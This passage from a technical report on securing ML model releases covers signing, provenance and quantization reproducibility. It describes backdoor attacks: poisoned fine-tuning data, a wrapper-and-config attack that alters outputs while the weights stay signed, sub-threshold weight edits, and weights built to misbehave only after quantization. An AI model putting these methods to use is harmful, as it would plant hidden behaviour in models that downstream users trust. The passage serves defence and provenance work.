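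For adapters, *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter that monitors activity inside the adapter while the model processes a prompt. In tests, it rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and accepted 96.6% of an equal number without them. The filter protects a running service but doesn't certify a release. It also needs a separate adapter, so it wouldn't help users who receive only the 8-billion-parameter team's merged weights.

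Detectors also raise false alarms because clean models can contain accidental triggers. Reese and colleagues found that a clean model can pick one up by, for instance, learning to associate cows with grass. A detection gate is still worth running on a model from an unfamiliar source, because it may catch a careless attacker. But a pass is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### A true record of a poisoned model

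Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred poisoned examples to the public dataset that the team uses for fine-tuning. The team records the dataset's digest, runs reviewed code on a trusted build platform and saves the weights as safetensors. The file check passes because the file contains only numbers, and the evaluation passes because none of the 3,000 prompts includes the trigger. The platform then signs an entirely accurate provenance record of the repository, commit and dataset, even though the model has a backdoor. As with the malicious TanStack packages, a stricter policy would not help, because the record matches what a customer should expect.

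Provenance records become useful if somebody later discovers the poisoned examples. An investigator can search the records for the dataset's digest and find every training run that used it. Each record also gives the digest of the model that the run produced, and searching for that digest leads to the adapters, merged models, quantized copies and container images that people made from the model. Without these records, the investigator would have to rely on model descriptions and people's memories.

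Searching provenance records for a poisoned dataset's digest finds only the models whose records include that digest. SLSA doesn't require a complete list of inputs, so training records have to add their datasets. A copy of the dataset in another format, or with a few rows removed, has a different digest and won't match. A model found this way may not have a working backdoor, because it may have been trained on too few poisoned examples or lost the behaviour in later training.

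At this point an evaluation gate becomes much more powerful, because the poisoned examples probably reveal the trigger. If the trigger works even one time in ten, 30 prompts that contain it have about a 96% chance of exposing the backdoor, so the team can test each model on the list in minutes. Repairing the models that fail is harder, because according to Reese and colleagues nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely. It is safer to retrain from a version that predates the use of the dataset, which the team can find in the provenance records.

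## What does signing a model prove?

The team can retrain from a clean version only if it can tell exactly which files belong to that version. A digest identifies one file, but the 8-billion-parameter release is a folder of perhaps a dozen, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing the whole folder at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025 after work by Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. A valid OMS signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It doesn't show how the files were made or whether the model is safe to use.

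### From a folder to one signature

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the signature as a separate file that accompanies the model, so a producer can sign any model format without changing it. The project's own tool, `model-signing`, creates the signature in four steps:

1. It computes a digest for every file in the folder.
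2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest, which has a fixed form so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, the format that build provenance also uses, and signs the statement.
4. It saves the statement, the signature and the material for checking them in one small file, such as `model.sig`.

Part of the manifest for the example release might look like this, with shortened digests:

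```
chat_template.jinja                 sha256  e81d...
config.json                         sha256  07fa...
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors    sha256  51be...
tokenizer.json                      sha256  c3d9...
```

A user who downloads the folder runs the tool again to verify it. The tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, computes fresh digests from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. Verification fails if even one character of the chat template has changed, if a file is missing or, by default, if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list.

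According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change log, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unlisted files. This is convenient when other software leaves harmless files in the folder, but it also lets an attacker add files without invalidating the signature. If the serving software uses an added template instead of the signed one, the model's behaviour changes but verification still passes.

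The change log also records a serious bug in version 1.0. When verification failed, the command-line tool still reported that it had passed and returned the exit code for success. A gate that relied on the exit code would have let a tampered model through. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but the failure is a good reason to test a verification gate occasionally with a deliberately altered model.

The producer could instead sign each file separately, but users would have to collect and check a dozen signatures. They could also end up with last month's template and this month's weights, a combination the producer never released, even though each file's signature is valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, recommends a signed manifest for this reason.

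A manifest also lets the tool hash several files at the same time and split very large files into portions with their own digests. If a repository offers the same weights in safetensors and pickle format, a user can verify just the copy they need. The tool can also compute a root digest from the manifest, so other documents, such as build provenance, can refer to the whole model by one value.

### Whose signature is it?

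OMS works with several kinds of key, the simplest being an ordinary key pair. A company that issues its own certificates can sign with one of those, and users check that the certificate traces back to the company's root certificate. A self-signed certificate has no authority behind it, so users need a trustworthy way to get it, as they would for a plain public key.

To verify a model with Sigstore, the user specifies which account or workflow should have signed it and which service should have confirmed that identity. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect a signature from `granite.preview@ibm.com`. A user who copies this identity from the page that provides the model is relying on that page to be correct.

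Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default for model training pipelines, partly because its public log makes it harder for a rogue insider to sign a model secretly in the company's name. Companies that don't want to use the public service can run a private Sigstore instance.

The Coalition for Secure AI also prefers short-lived certificates to permanent keys, which attackers can steal. It cites the SolarWinds attack as an example, but short-lived certificates would not have prevented that attack. The attackers altered the software during the build, and the company then signed it through its normal process.

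### Vouching for files and vouching for a process

The Coalition for Secure AI separates three kinds of claim that a producer can sign, so a signature on a model does not necessarily prove the model's origin.

| Claim | What the signer asserts | In the example release | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has these digests | The team signs the finished folder | How the team made the weights |
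| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | The training platform signs a record of the script, base model and dataset | Whether the inputs were any good |
| Property | The model has this property | An evaluation job signs the model's test score | Whether the test was adequate |

An OMS signature is an integrity claim. In the earlier example, a colleague overwrites "model-final" at 11:30, after the original file has passed its gates. If the publishing job signs whatever file is there at noon, the signature is valid for the wrong weights, and every user's verification succeeds. Provenance from the intended training and merge jobs could expose the mistake, because it would contain a different digest.

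The team can also avoid the problem by signing the weights as soon as the merge finishes and having the publishing job verify that signature. The Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. It considers a second attestation at publication worthwhile because the two record different events.

If the training infrastructure is trustworthy and everyone verifies the signatures, users can trust that they have the model the team trained. Google (2025) goes further and writes that under these conditions "each model user can trust the model". That is too strong, because in the earlier example of a poisoned public dataset, the model had a backdoor even though nobody compromised the infrastructure.

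A signature can help a producer show that a tampered copy isn't its own. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but a valid signature on a harmful model is evidence that the producer released it.

### OMS and provenance today

OMS does not yet produce signed provenance. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described training data sources and hardware details as metadata that OMS would include later. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, approved that September, listed signed provenance as a goal for future releases. Version 1.1.1 of the tool was still current in May 2026, and the change log up to that version lists new key types and hash functions but no provenance.

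OMS signatures may never include provenance. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub user ralphbean proposes limiting the OMS signature to integrity and publishing provenance as a separate attestation about the same model. A model can gain attestations for years after its release, for instance when somebody scans it again. If the OMS signature covered the file that holds all its attestations, each addition would invalidate the signature.

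The drawback is that someone could delete the provenance without invalidating the model's signature. Ralphbean answers that users who care about provenance should have a policy that requires it, which is reasonable, since they need a policy to check its contents anyway. A producer can already keep the two separate by signing the folder with OMS and having its build platform issue SLSA provenance for the root digest.

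The Coalition for Secure AI sets out a path in three levels, which the example team could follow like this:

- **Level 1:** The team signs its finished model, so users can check the files and the signer.
- **Level 2:** The team links its signature to those of the base model and other dependencies, so users can follow the chain back.
- **Level 3:** The team adds structured records of how it trained and tested the model, and users' software applies a policy to them automatically.

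The team can reach Level 1 by itself in an afternoon, but Level 2 depends on other producers because the chain stops at the first unsigned base model or dataset. The guidance acknowledges this and tells organisations to plan for partial chains.

### What the model hubs sign

NVIDIA has the most complete deployment of model signing. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, and users can verify the signature with the company's public certificate. Users can therefore detect changes made after signing, but not changes made between training and signing.

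Most NGC users may never check a model's signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for serving models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums. Users have to verify the signature separately with the `model-signing` tool. An intruder could replace the checksum along with the model, as with any unsigned digest.

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, is less far along. The case study describes an experiment and a prototype, although OpenSSF names Kaggle alongside NGC as a hub that has integrated OMS. Authors upload their models as usual, and the software signs them automatically.

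Automatic signing at upload takes authors almost no effort, which may be the only way to get most of them to sign. But it also makes the signature weaker evidence, because a thief with an author's password could upload different weights and the hub would presumably sign those too. The signature does protect users from changes made after upload, on the hub or in transit.

According to ralphbean in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, Hugging Face did not sign uploaded models in late 2025, though the OMS project hoped to change that. Producers don't have to wait for a hub to sign their models, because an OMS signature is an ordinary file they can upload with the model. IBM already signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

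### Signing the weights but not the template

A signature protects only the files in its manifest, and producers often sign the weights or the container image but not the accompanying text files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a study from August 2026, demonstrates an attack that needs only those unsigned files.

The attack uses a wrapper script, which builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put two values in the configuration file. One was a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The other was a SHA-256 digest of the wrapper's text, excluding comments and spacing.

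Each time the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both values. If they match those in the configuration file, it alters the answer, for instance by adding a banner or a disclaimer. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The weights are untouched, and someone who inspects only the configuration file finds two meaningless strings.

The researchers tested the attack on 15 models. Without any defence, the altered output got through 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When the weights or packages were signed but the wrapper and configuration file were not, it got through 73 to 82% of the time. Most task scores barely changed. Accuracy on a sentiment classification test fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so an evaluation gate that checked only the score would probably have missed the attack. The researchers also uploaded a demonstration app to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site raised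 a security warning.

Partial signing probably gave no real protection against this attack, despite its apparent benefit. Verifying the weights can't stop a wrapper from adding a banner, because the check doesn't cover the wrapper. The study attributes success rates below 100% to factors such as how the output was formatted, parsed and filtered.

According to the study, signing the entire release, including the weights, wrapper and metadata, and verifying it at inference time (when the model is answering requests) prevents the attack "by construction". This is an argument, not an experimental result. It is sound because any edit to a signed wrapper changes its digest, but it assumes that the user insists on the original producer's signature. The attacker in the study uploads a modified copy of a harmless model and could sign that copy under their own name.

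The demonstration is also more elaborate than a real attack would need to be. The secret key must be on the machine that runs the wrapper, which would be difficult to arrange on a stranger's server. A plain malicious edit to a template requires no key, although a scanner would be more likely to detect it.

People edit templates and configuration files long after they download a model, so a check at download would miss a malicious edit made a week later. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes software that verifies a model's signature before programs in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers) can use the model.

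An OMS signature on the model folder won't cover a wrapper that belongs to the application, as wrappers often do. In the example release, the wrapper would be in the container image with the rest of the serving software, so the team would need to sign the image as well. A customer who legitimately changes the template breaks the team's signature and has to sign the new version under their own name.

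NVIDIA also applies OMS to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can use. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the whole directory by default because that is what a reviewer has to examine. The same reasoning applies to a model and its templates.

### How long does it take to check a large model?

Verifying a model every time it starts means rehashing all its weights. Published hashing speeds vary widely. *Sentry* reports that GPT2-XL, an older model that took up 8.6 GB in its tests, needed up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The slowest speed was therefore about 0.33 GB per second.

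In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to verify 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. They also write that a single 100 GB model can take several minutes, though at those speeds it would take 36 to 72 seconds. The table uses the lowest and highest of these speeds.

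| Size of model | At 0.33 GB per second | At 2.8 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB (the example release) | 48 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 GB | 5 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 GB | 50 minutes | 6 minutes |

This delay is minor for somebody who has just downloaded the example model, since the download takes more than two minutes at one gigabit per second. It matters more to a service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises, or to a company that wants to recheck thousands of variants often.

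GPUs can hash much faster, but not with the usual method, because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes each block independently, so a GPU can work on many at once. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating until one digest is left. For 16 GB of weights, that means about two million blocks and 21 rounds of pairing.

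On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the fastest version of *Sentry* ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. Speedups were smaller with the more common SHA-256 because CPUs have special instructions for it. They were at most 30 times on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100, a data centre GPU. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a simpler version that first copied all the weights into one block needed an extra 8.6 GB.

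These speedups probably overstate what an OMS user would gain. *Sentry* uses a baseline that hashes the model as one long sequence on the CPU, but the OMS tool can hash several files in parallel. Since version 1.1.0 it has also supported BLAKE3, a hash function designed for parallel work. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models of 100 GB or more.

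Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar GPU method for models of that size and expect it to cut the time from minutes to seconds, but they give no measured speeds. Transfer time also limits the speed. At the 32 GB per second they cite between main memory and a GPU, moving 100 GB takes about three seconds, though a server has to load the weights anyway.

Checking the weights on the GPU also narrows the gap between verification and use. A CPU tool verifies the files on disk before the serving software loads them into GPU memory, so an attacker with access to the machine could change the weights in between. *Sentry* checks the weights after they reach the GPU, so it would detect a change made during loading.

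*Sentry*'s tree digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so a producer has to sign the tree digest for users to check the weights this way. The check also covers only the weights in GPU memory, not the tokenizer, template or wrapper. Those files usually total a few megabytes, which an ordinary CPU can hash in a fraction of a second. If rehashing 16 GB at every start takes too long, a server can still recheck the small files each time. An attack like the one in *Conjunctive Poisoning* changes only those files.

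## Can provenance follow a model from training data to the copy people run?

A user can verify every file in a model's folder without learning anything about the data behind the weights. Provenance can fill that gap if each step that changes the model leaves a signed record, from the first training run to the compressed copy somebody runs on a laptop. Producers can already write such records for training, but outsiders can't realistically check them by repeating the run. Quantization, the compression step, is much easier to repeat, but Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that none of 198 popular repositories of quantized models recorded everything a checker would need.

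### A training run as a build

Google's idea of treating training as a build fits SLSA's provenance format fairly well. When the team with the 8-billion-parameter model trains its adapter, it could fill in the main fields as follows.

| Field | Content for the adapter's training run |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The adapter's digest |
| `externalParameters` | The training repository and version tag, the settings file, and the names of the dataset and base model |
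| `resolvedDependencies` | Digests of the dataset, base model and container image, and the exact commit of the training script |
| `builder` | The platform that runs the training cluster |
| `metadata` | The run's ID and its start and finish times |

The merge is a second build, with the adapter and the base model as dependencies, and packing the container image is a third. A verifier can follow the chain backwards by digest. The image's provenance lists the digest of the merged weights, so the verifier looks for the record whose subject is that digest. That record comes from the merge job and lists the adapter's digest, which leads to the training run and its dataset. If a colleague had merged the weights by hand, the search would find no matching record.

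A training run has dozens of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, any of which can affect the weights. As with shell commands, the team can keep the settings in a file in the repository and record only the repository and commit.

The analogy between training a model and building software is weakest at the builder. SLSA's higher levels assume a build platform that the people starting builds can't tamper with. On many training clusters, the engineers who start a job can also log in to the machines and edit the job's files while it runs. The cluster's provenance record may still be accurate, but a customer who relies on it is also trusting those engineers.

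### Data that changes or stays private

If the team's fine-tuning dataset is a single file, one digest identifies it. Pretraining data is harder to identify. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry coalition best known for signed labels on photos and videos, notes that a language model's dataset can contain trillions of items and that each model may use only a fraction of them. An attacker can also poison a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered for training. Neither change would alter a digest of the whole collection, so the record also needs to include the selection and order, or the code and random seed that produced them.

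Web pages can change after a crawler has copied them, so a list of URLs can't show what a model was trained on. The producer has to keep and hash its own copy of the pages.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing each document separately and joining the digests in a Merkle tree, the structure that *Sentry* uses for weights. The producer signs only the root. In the proposal's example of 15 million documents, the tree has 24 levels, so 24 digests (768 bytes) are enough to prove that one document belongs to the collection. The producer can give this proof to an auditor without revealing the other documents. Proving that a document is absent is harder because it could be anywhere in the tree. The auditor would need all 15 million digests and would still miss a copy with one changed character.

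Separate digests would also make poisoned data easier to trace, because removing a few rows from the dataset doesn't change the digests of the remaining documents. The producer has to save the full list of digests, since nobody can search for a document using only the root.

A company that trains on medical records can publish the root of its dataset without publishing the data. Outsiders learn almost nothing from the root alone. But if an auditor later asks to see the dataset, the company can't substitute a cleaner one, because the substitute's root wouldn't match the published root.

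### Runs that last weeks and don't repeat

A typical software build takes minutes, but training a large model can take weeks. When machines fail, the run restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Engineers may also lower the learning rate or drop a bad batch of data mid-run. A record of only the starting inputs and the final weights would omit these restarts and changes.

C2PA suggests treating each checkpoint as a model with its own record, which lists the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. Anyone reading the chain of records can then see where the data changed and trace two later releases back to the checkpoint they share.

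Even a complete record doesn't let an outsider reproduce the weights exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. GPUs split large sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the parts in a different order each time. These tiny differences carry into every later training update and can grow. Repeating the training will therefore usually produce a different digest even if nobody tampered with the model, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but anyone repeating the run would still need matching hardware and software, and the money to train the model again.

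### Several organisations in one chain

One organisation trains the example's base model, the team fine-tunes it, and another may quantize the result. Each can vouch only for its own step, so if the base model's developer publishes no training record, the provenance chain goes back only as far as the base model's digest.

C2PA recommends that a fine-tuned model list two signed ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. An adapter that ships separately is harder to describe because it does nothing without its base. A producer can describe the adapter as a fine-tuned model or describe the pair as two models working together, but C2PA has no guidance yet for the second option. The team avoids this choice by merging the adapter into the base, but the provenance record then has to name the exact version of the base.

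### Three formats for recording lineage

CycloneDX, a format from the software security foundation OWASP, has a version for AI called an ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials). According to CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, an ML-BOM can list a model's files, datasets, tokenizer, chat template and base model, along with the hardware and software used in training. Its `formulation` section can describe the training run task by task. Producers can describe a private dataset in the ML-BOM itself when there is no public entry to link to.

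Its rival is SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project that divides its format into nine profiles. The AI profile covers AI systems and models. A sample record from the SPDX AI group includes a model's version, download location, field of use, energy consumption and training settings. Separate profiles cover datasets and builds. According to SPDX, the build profile records parameters, start and end times and environment variables, which makes it the closest of the three to SLSA provenance. But SPDX makes only the core profile mandatory, so a valid document can omit the build information.

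Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. It defines five linked records, for the training data, the weights, an optional quantized version, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record has a signature and the hash of the record before it, so a customer could in theory trace an answer back to the dataset. But in the March version, the weights record has no field for a base model or for the training code, so the example team would have nowhere to enter most of what determines its model's behaviour.

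| Format | What it can record | Signed? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Files, datasets, base model, tokenizer, template and training steps | Optional | International standard; the December 2025 edition covers version 1.7 |
| SPDX AI profile | Model description, settings and energy use, with other profiles for datasets and builds | No signature in version 2.3; producers can sign the file separately | Part of SPDX 3; release candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026 |
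| Sharif's draft | Linked records from training data to individual answers | Every record | Individual draft without IETF endorsement; the first version expired in October 2026 |

The entries in the status column are changing. In *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, OWASP CycloneDX promised version 2.0 for the autumn of 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma to approve it in December. It says each finding in a document will include the evidence and the name of whoever made the finding. SPDX (2026) warned that features in its release candidate could still change, and ISO has a draft standard that includes the AI and dataset profiles. Liu and Tsai date a second version of Sharif's draft to 26 August.

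Sharif's claim that CycloneDX and SPDX offer no cryptographic verification is too harsh on CycloneDX, which has a signature field. However, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes that field optional and, at the top level, requires only the format's name and version number. A document can omit the datasets, the training steps and the signature and still have every required entry. The guide's example of a fine-tuned model names Meta's Llama 3.2 as the ancestor without a commit or digest, so a reader couldn't tell which version of the base model the producer had used.

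### Why a list of ingredients doesn't prove a process

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) notes that the standard has no mechanism for checking whether a document is accurate or complete. A dishonest producer could train a model on a clean dataset and a poisoned one, list only the clean one, and sign the list. Every digest in it would match a real file, and nobody could detect the omission by checking the document alone, because the producer wrote all of it.

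In Sharif's chain, the record for the weights includes the hash of the record for the training data. This proves that the signer had seen the training data record, but not that the training job read the data. The sample data record also has fields stating that all documents are licensed and that screening flagged none of them. Signing these fields identifies who made the claims, which is useful in a dispute, but doesn't prove they are true.

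The producer can't edit SLSA provenance from an isolated platform, so it is stronger evidence than a record the producer controls. Trusted hardware can provide similar evidence when the producer owns the machines. Anyone with the inputs can also repeat the process and compare the results. This is practical for quantization, but large training runs are too expensive to repeat and their results vary too much.

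### From the signed model to a quantized copy

Many people run open-weight models with llama.cpp, a program that works on ordinary computers and reads files in the GGUF format. Each file holds the model's weights, tokenizer and chat template. The team's 16 GB model shrinks to about 5 GB in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit version.

To make this version, llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks and replaces most of them with 4-bit codes. Each block has a scale, which converts the codes back into approximate weights. The software searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. Publishers often guide the search with an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics that they collect by running the model on sample text.

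Liu and Tsai write the conversion as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the number format for each part of the model, C is the imatrix, and M is the tokenizer, template and other metadata. E is the environment, which includes the llama.cpp version, the compiler and the processor type.

Suppose the team signs the model file W, and a stranger then quantizes the model and signs the resulting file, Q. Both signatures are valid, but the two files' digests are unrelated, so comparing them can't show that Q came from W. The stranger could insert a backdoor during the conversion and still produce a valid signature. The stranger could also sign a statement that Q came from W, but a customer would have no evidence beyond that claim.

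A verifier can link Q to W by recomputing Q. They check the team's signature on W, run the conversion with the same inputs, and compare the digest of the result with the digest of Q. If the digests match, Q is exactly what an untampered conversion of W produces, so it doesn't matter who made it. Since llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary processor, many people could do this check, and others could rely on their published results.

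Reproducible builds apply the same method to software. Debian, a Linux distribution, rebuilds its packages under varied conditions, and more than 96% of those in one release come out identical. Developers can often remove the causes of the remaining differences, such as timestamps. With quantized models, Liu and Tsai found differences in the weights, so rebuilders have to match the parts of the environment that affect the weights or prevent those parts from affecting them.

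### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. The remaining 198 came from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they checked whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights and any imatrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and the environment. They read only the start of each file, where GGUF keeps its metadata, and searched each repository page's description.

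None of the 198 passed. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no file could have met that requirement through its metadata. The page descriptions could have included the missing information, but only 19 gave the llama.cpp version, and 18 of those used templates from two publishers. None gave the compiler, the processor type or the setting that mattered most.

The weights and any imatrix were much easier to find, and seemed to be available for 148 repositories (75%). This is an upper limit because public weights for the declared base model counted even when the GGUF file came from a fine-tuned version. Requiring the repository itself to include a full-precision GGUF file lowers the figure to 111 (56%).

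The score of zero therefore measures what publishers write down, not whether the files can be reproduced. A verifier can try likely environments until one gives a match, and Liu and Tsai's own trial found that this works for at least three files in the sample.

### Rebuilding eight published files

The trial used four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository contained the full-precision weights, the imatrix and two quantized versions: a 4-bit Q4_K_M file and an 8-bit Q8_0 file. Its page also gave the llama.cpp version. Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight quantized files using only this information and the standard recipe.

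They then added the publisher's actual recipe and a compiler setting that affects rounding, both of which the pages had omitted. The table shows how many files matched on x86 processors (used in most PCs and servers) and arm64 processors (used in recent Macs).

| Files | Page information only | With both details, x86 | With both details, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
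| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The label "Q4_K_M" was not specific enough to reproduce the published files. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some parts at 32 bits and stored others at five, six or eight. Each published file's header contains the actual recipe, which a verifier can copy. Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 of the publisher's versions of the smallest model using the recipes, but none using the names alone. Reproducing the same publisher's 4-bit version of IBM's Granite 3B also required an unlisted recipe.

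The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless. In each file, one part of the model contained blocks of zeros, which the two processors stored as different codes with the same meaning. The remaining failure, the 7-billion-parameter model's 4-bit file, is more troubling because none of six environments reproduced it, and the best attempt matched only half of its parts. The publisher had made the file with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on. Older files may be impossible to check unless the publisher remembers which machine produced them.

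These matches cover only the weights. Liu and Tsai left out the metadata because llama.cpp writes the imatrix file's local path into it. The metadata also contains a GGUF file's chat template, so a verifier who wants to rule out a tampered template has to remove the path and compare the rest of the metadata.

The trial also started from the publisher's full-precision GGUF files, which are conversions of the developers' safetensors weights. To trace a file back to the developer's signature, a verifier has to repeat that conversion as well. Liu and Tsai did this for one model and got an identical result.

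### The compiler setting

The second detail is floating-point contraction. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or combine the two steps and round once. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 first gives 0.01, while the combined calculation gives 0.0088. When two scales for a block are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which scale llama.cpp picks and therefore the block's codes.

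Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arm64 Mac and an x86 Linux machine. With default settings, three of the four quantized versions differed between the machines, but all four were identical once they turned contraction off. The default build on the x86 machine already worked without contraction, which is why the recipe alone was enough on that machine in the eight-file trial.

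Turning contraction off has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test covered only two combinations of processor and compiler, and other machines may add further differences. Still, llama.cpp could turn contraction off by default with little downside. A proposal to do so, which was also the first report of the problem, was still waiting for approval in September 2026.

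Liu and Tsai recalculated the imatrix from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the published file exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the new imatrix changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own imatrix, and the provenance record should include its digest. A full training run is very unlikely to repeat exactly either, since it runs a model over far more text and updates the weights as it goes.

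### What a quantizer should sign

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of all the inputs: the digest of the original weights W, the recipe, the importance matrix (imatrix), the metadata and the environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log. SLSA's format can already record these inputs, with the imatrix as a dependency and the compiler settings as parameters. No specification that Liu and Tsai examined requires both.

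Sharif's draft has a record for quantization that includes a digest of the quantizing program. The digest identifies the program but doesn't specify how to build an equivalent one for another processor. The draft also suggests measuring the error that quantization adds to each layer and rejecting a file whose error exceeds a threshold. That would let a verifier accept small differences that aren't malicious, but an attacker can also make changes small enough to pass.

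Liu and Tsai tested how many changes could go undetected this way. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about two million small random edits, or just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, could pass for ordinary differences between environments. Careful edits can do more damage. By slightly changing the weights that represent a single word, with every edit below the thresholds, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. An exact comparison would have caught all of these edits.

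Checking a random sample of blocks is no substitute either. If an attacker alters m of a file's N blocks and a verifier recomputes k of them, the chance of finding a change is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. For a 95% chance of finding a change, the verifier must recompute roughly 810,000 blocks if 100 are bad, and 95% of the file if only one is. They may also have to download all the original weights to confirm that the sampled inputs are genuine, in which case they might as well convert the whole model.

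### Attacks that survive an exact match

An exact match proves that the file came from the recorded conversion, but the inputs may still be malicious. A publisher could choose an imatrix that damages the model, for instance by giving low importance to weights that support a safety behaviour, and anyone who rebuilds with the same imatrix will get the same file. The record identifies the imatrix, but somebody still has to judge whether it is reasonable.

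An attacker can also prepare the original weights so that quantizing them produces a malicious model. Quantization rounds a range of values to the same code, which gives the attacker some freedom to choose full-precision weights that behave well but misbehave once llama.cpp has rounded them. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for an attack of this kind, although Liu and Tsai could not get published attack code to work on a much smaller model. Because the quantizer works correctly, everyone who rebuilds the malicious file gets an identical copy, and every record in Sharif's chain would be valid.

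The model in this attack is designed to pass any test at full precision, so an evaluation gate has to run on the quantized file. The example team could quantize its own model, test each version and sign the ones that pass. But people outside the team also make versions with other recipes, and the team has never tested those.

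## How can a check's result become evidence for outsiders?

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model can test every quantized copy it makes, but a customer who downloads one has only the team's word that it passed. The job that runs the check can turn the result into evidence by signing a statement that names the exact file and the outcome. The customer's systems can then require that statement before they run the model. Engineers call this an admission check, which decides whether to accept an artifact by comparing its attestations with a policy at the point where somebody receives or deploys it.

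### Writing down what a gate found

The in-toto format used for build provenance can also hold test results if only the predicate is changed. Its test predicate has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link to the full run, and the names of the tests that passed, gave a warning or failed. After testing the merged weights for version 1.4, the team's evaluation job could sign this statement, with digests and addresses shortened as before.

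```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-final", "digest": { "sha256": "c07a..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "in-toto.io/attestation/test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "safety-prompts", "digest": { "sha256": "44d9..." } }
    ],
    "url": "ci.example/runs/8790",
    "passedTests": ["harmful-requests", "accuracy-threshold"],
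    "warnedTests": [],
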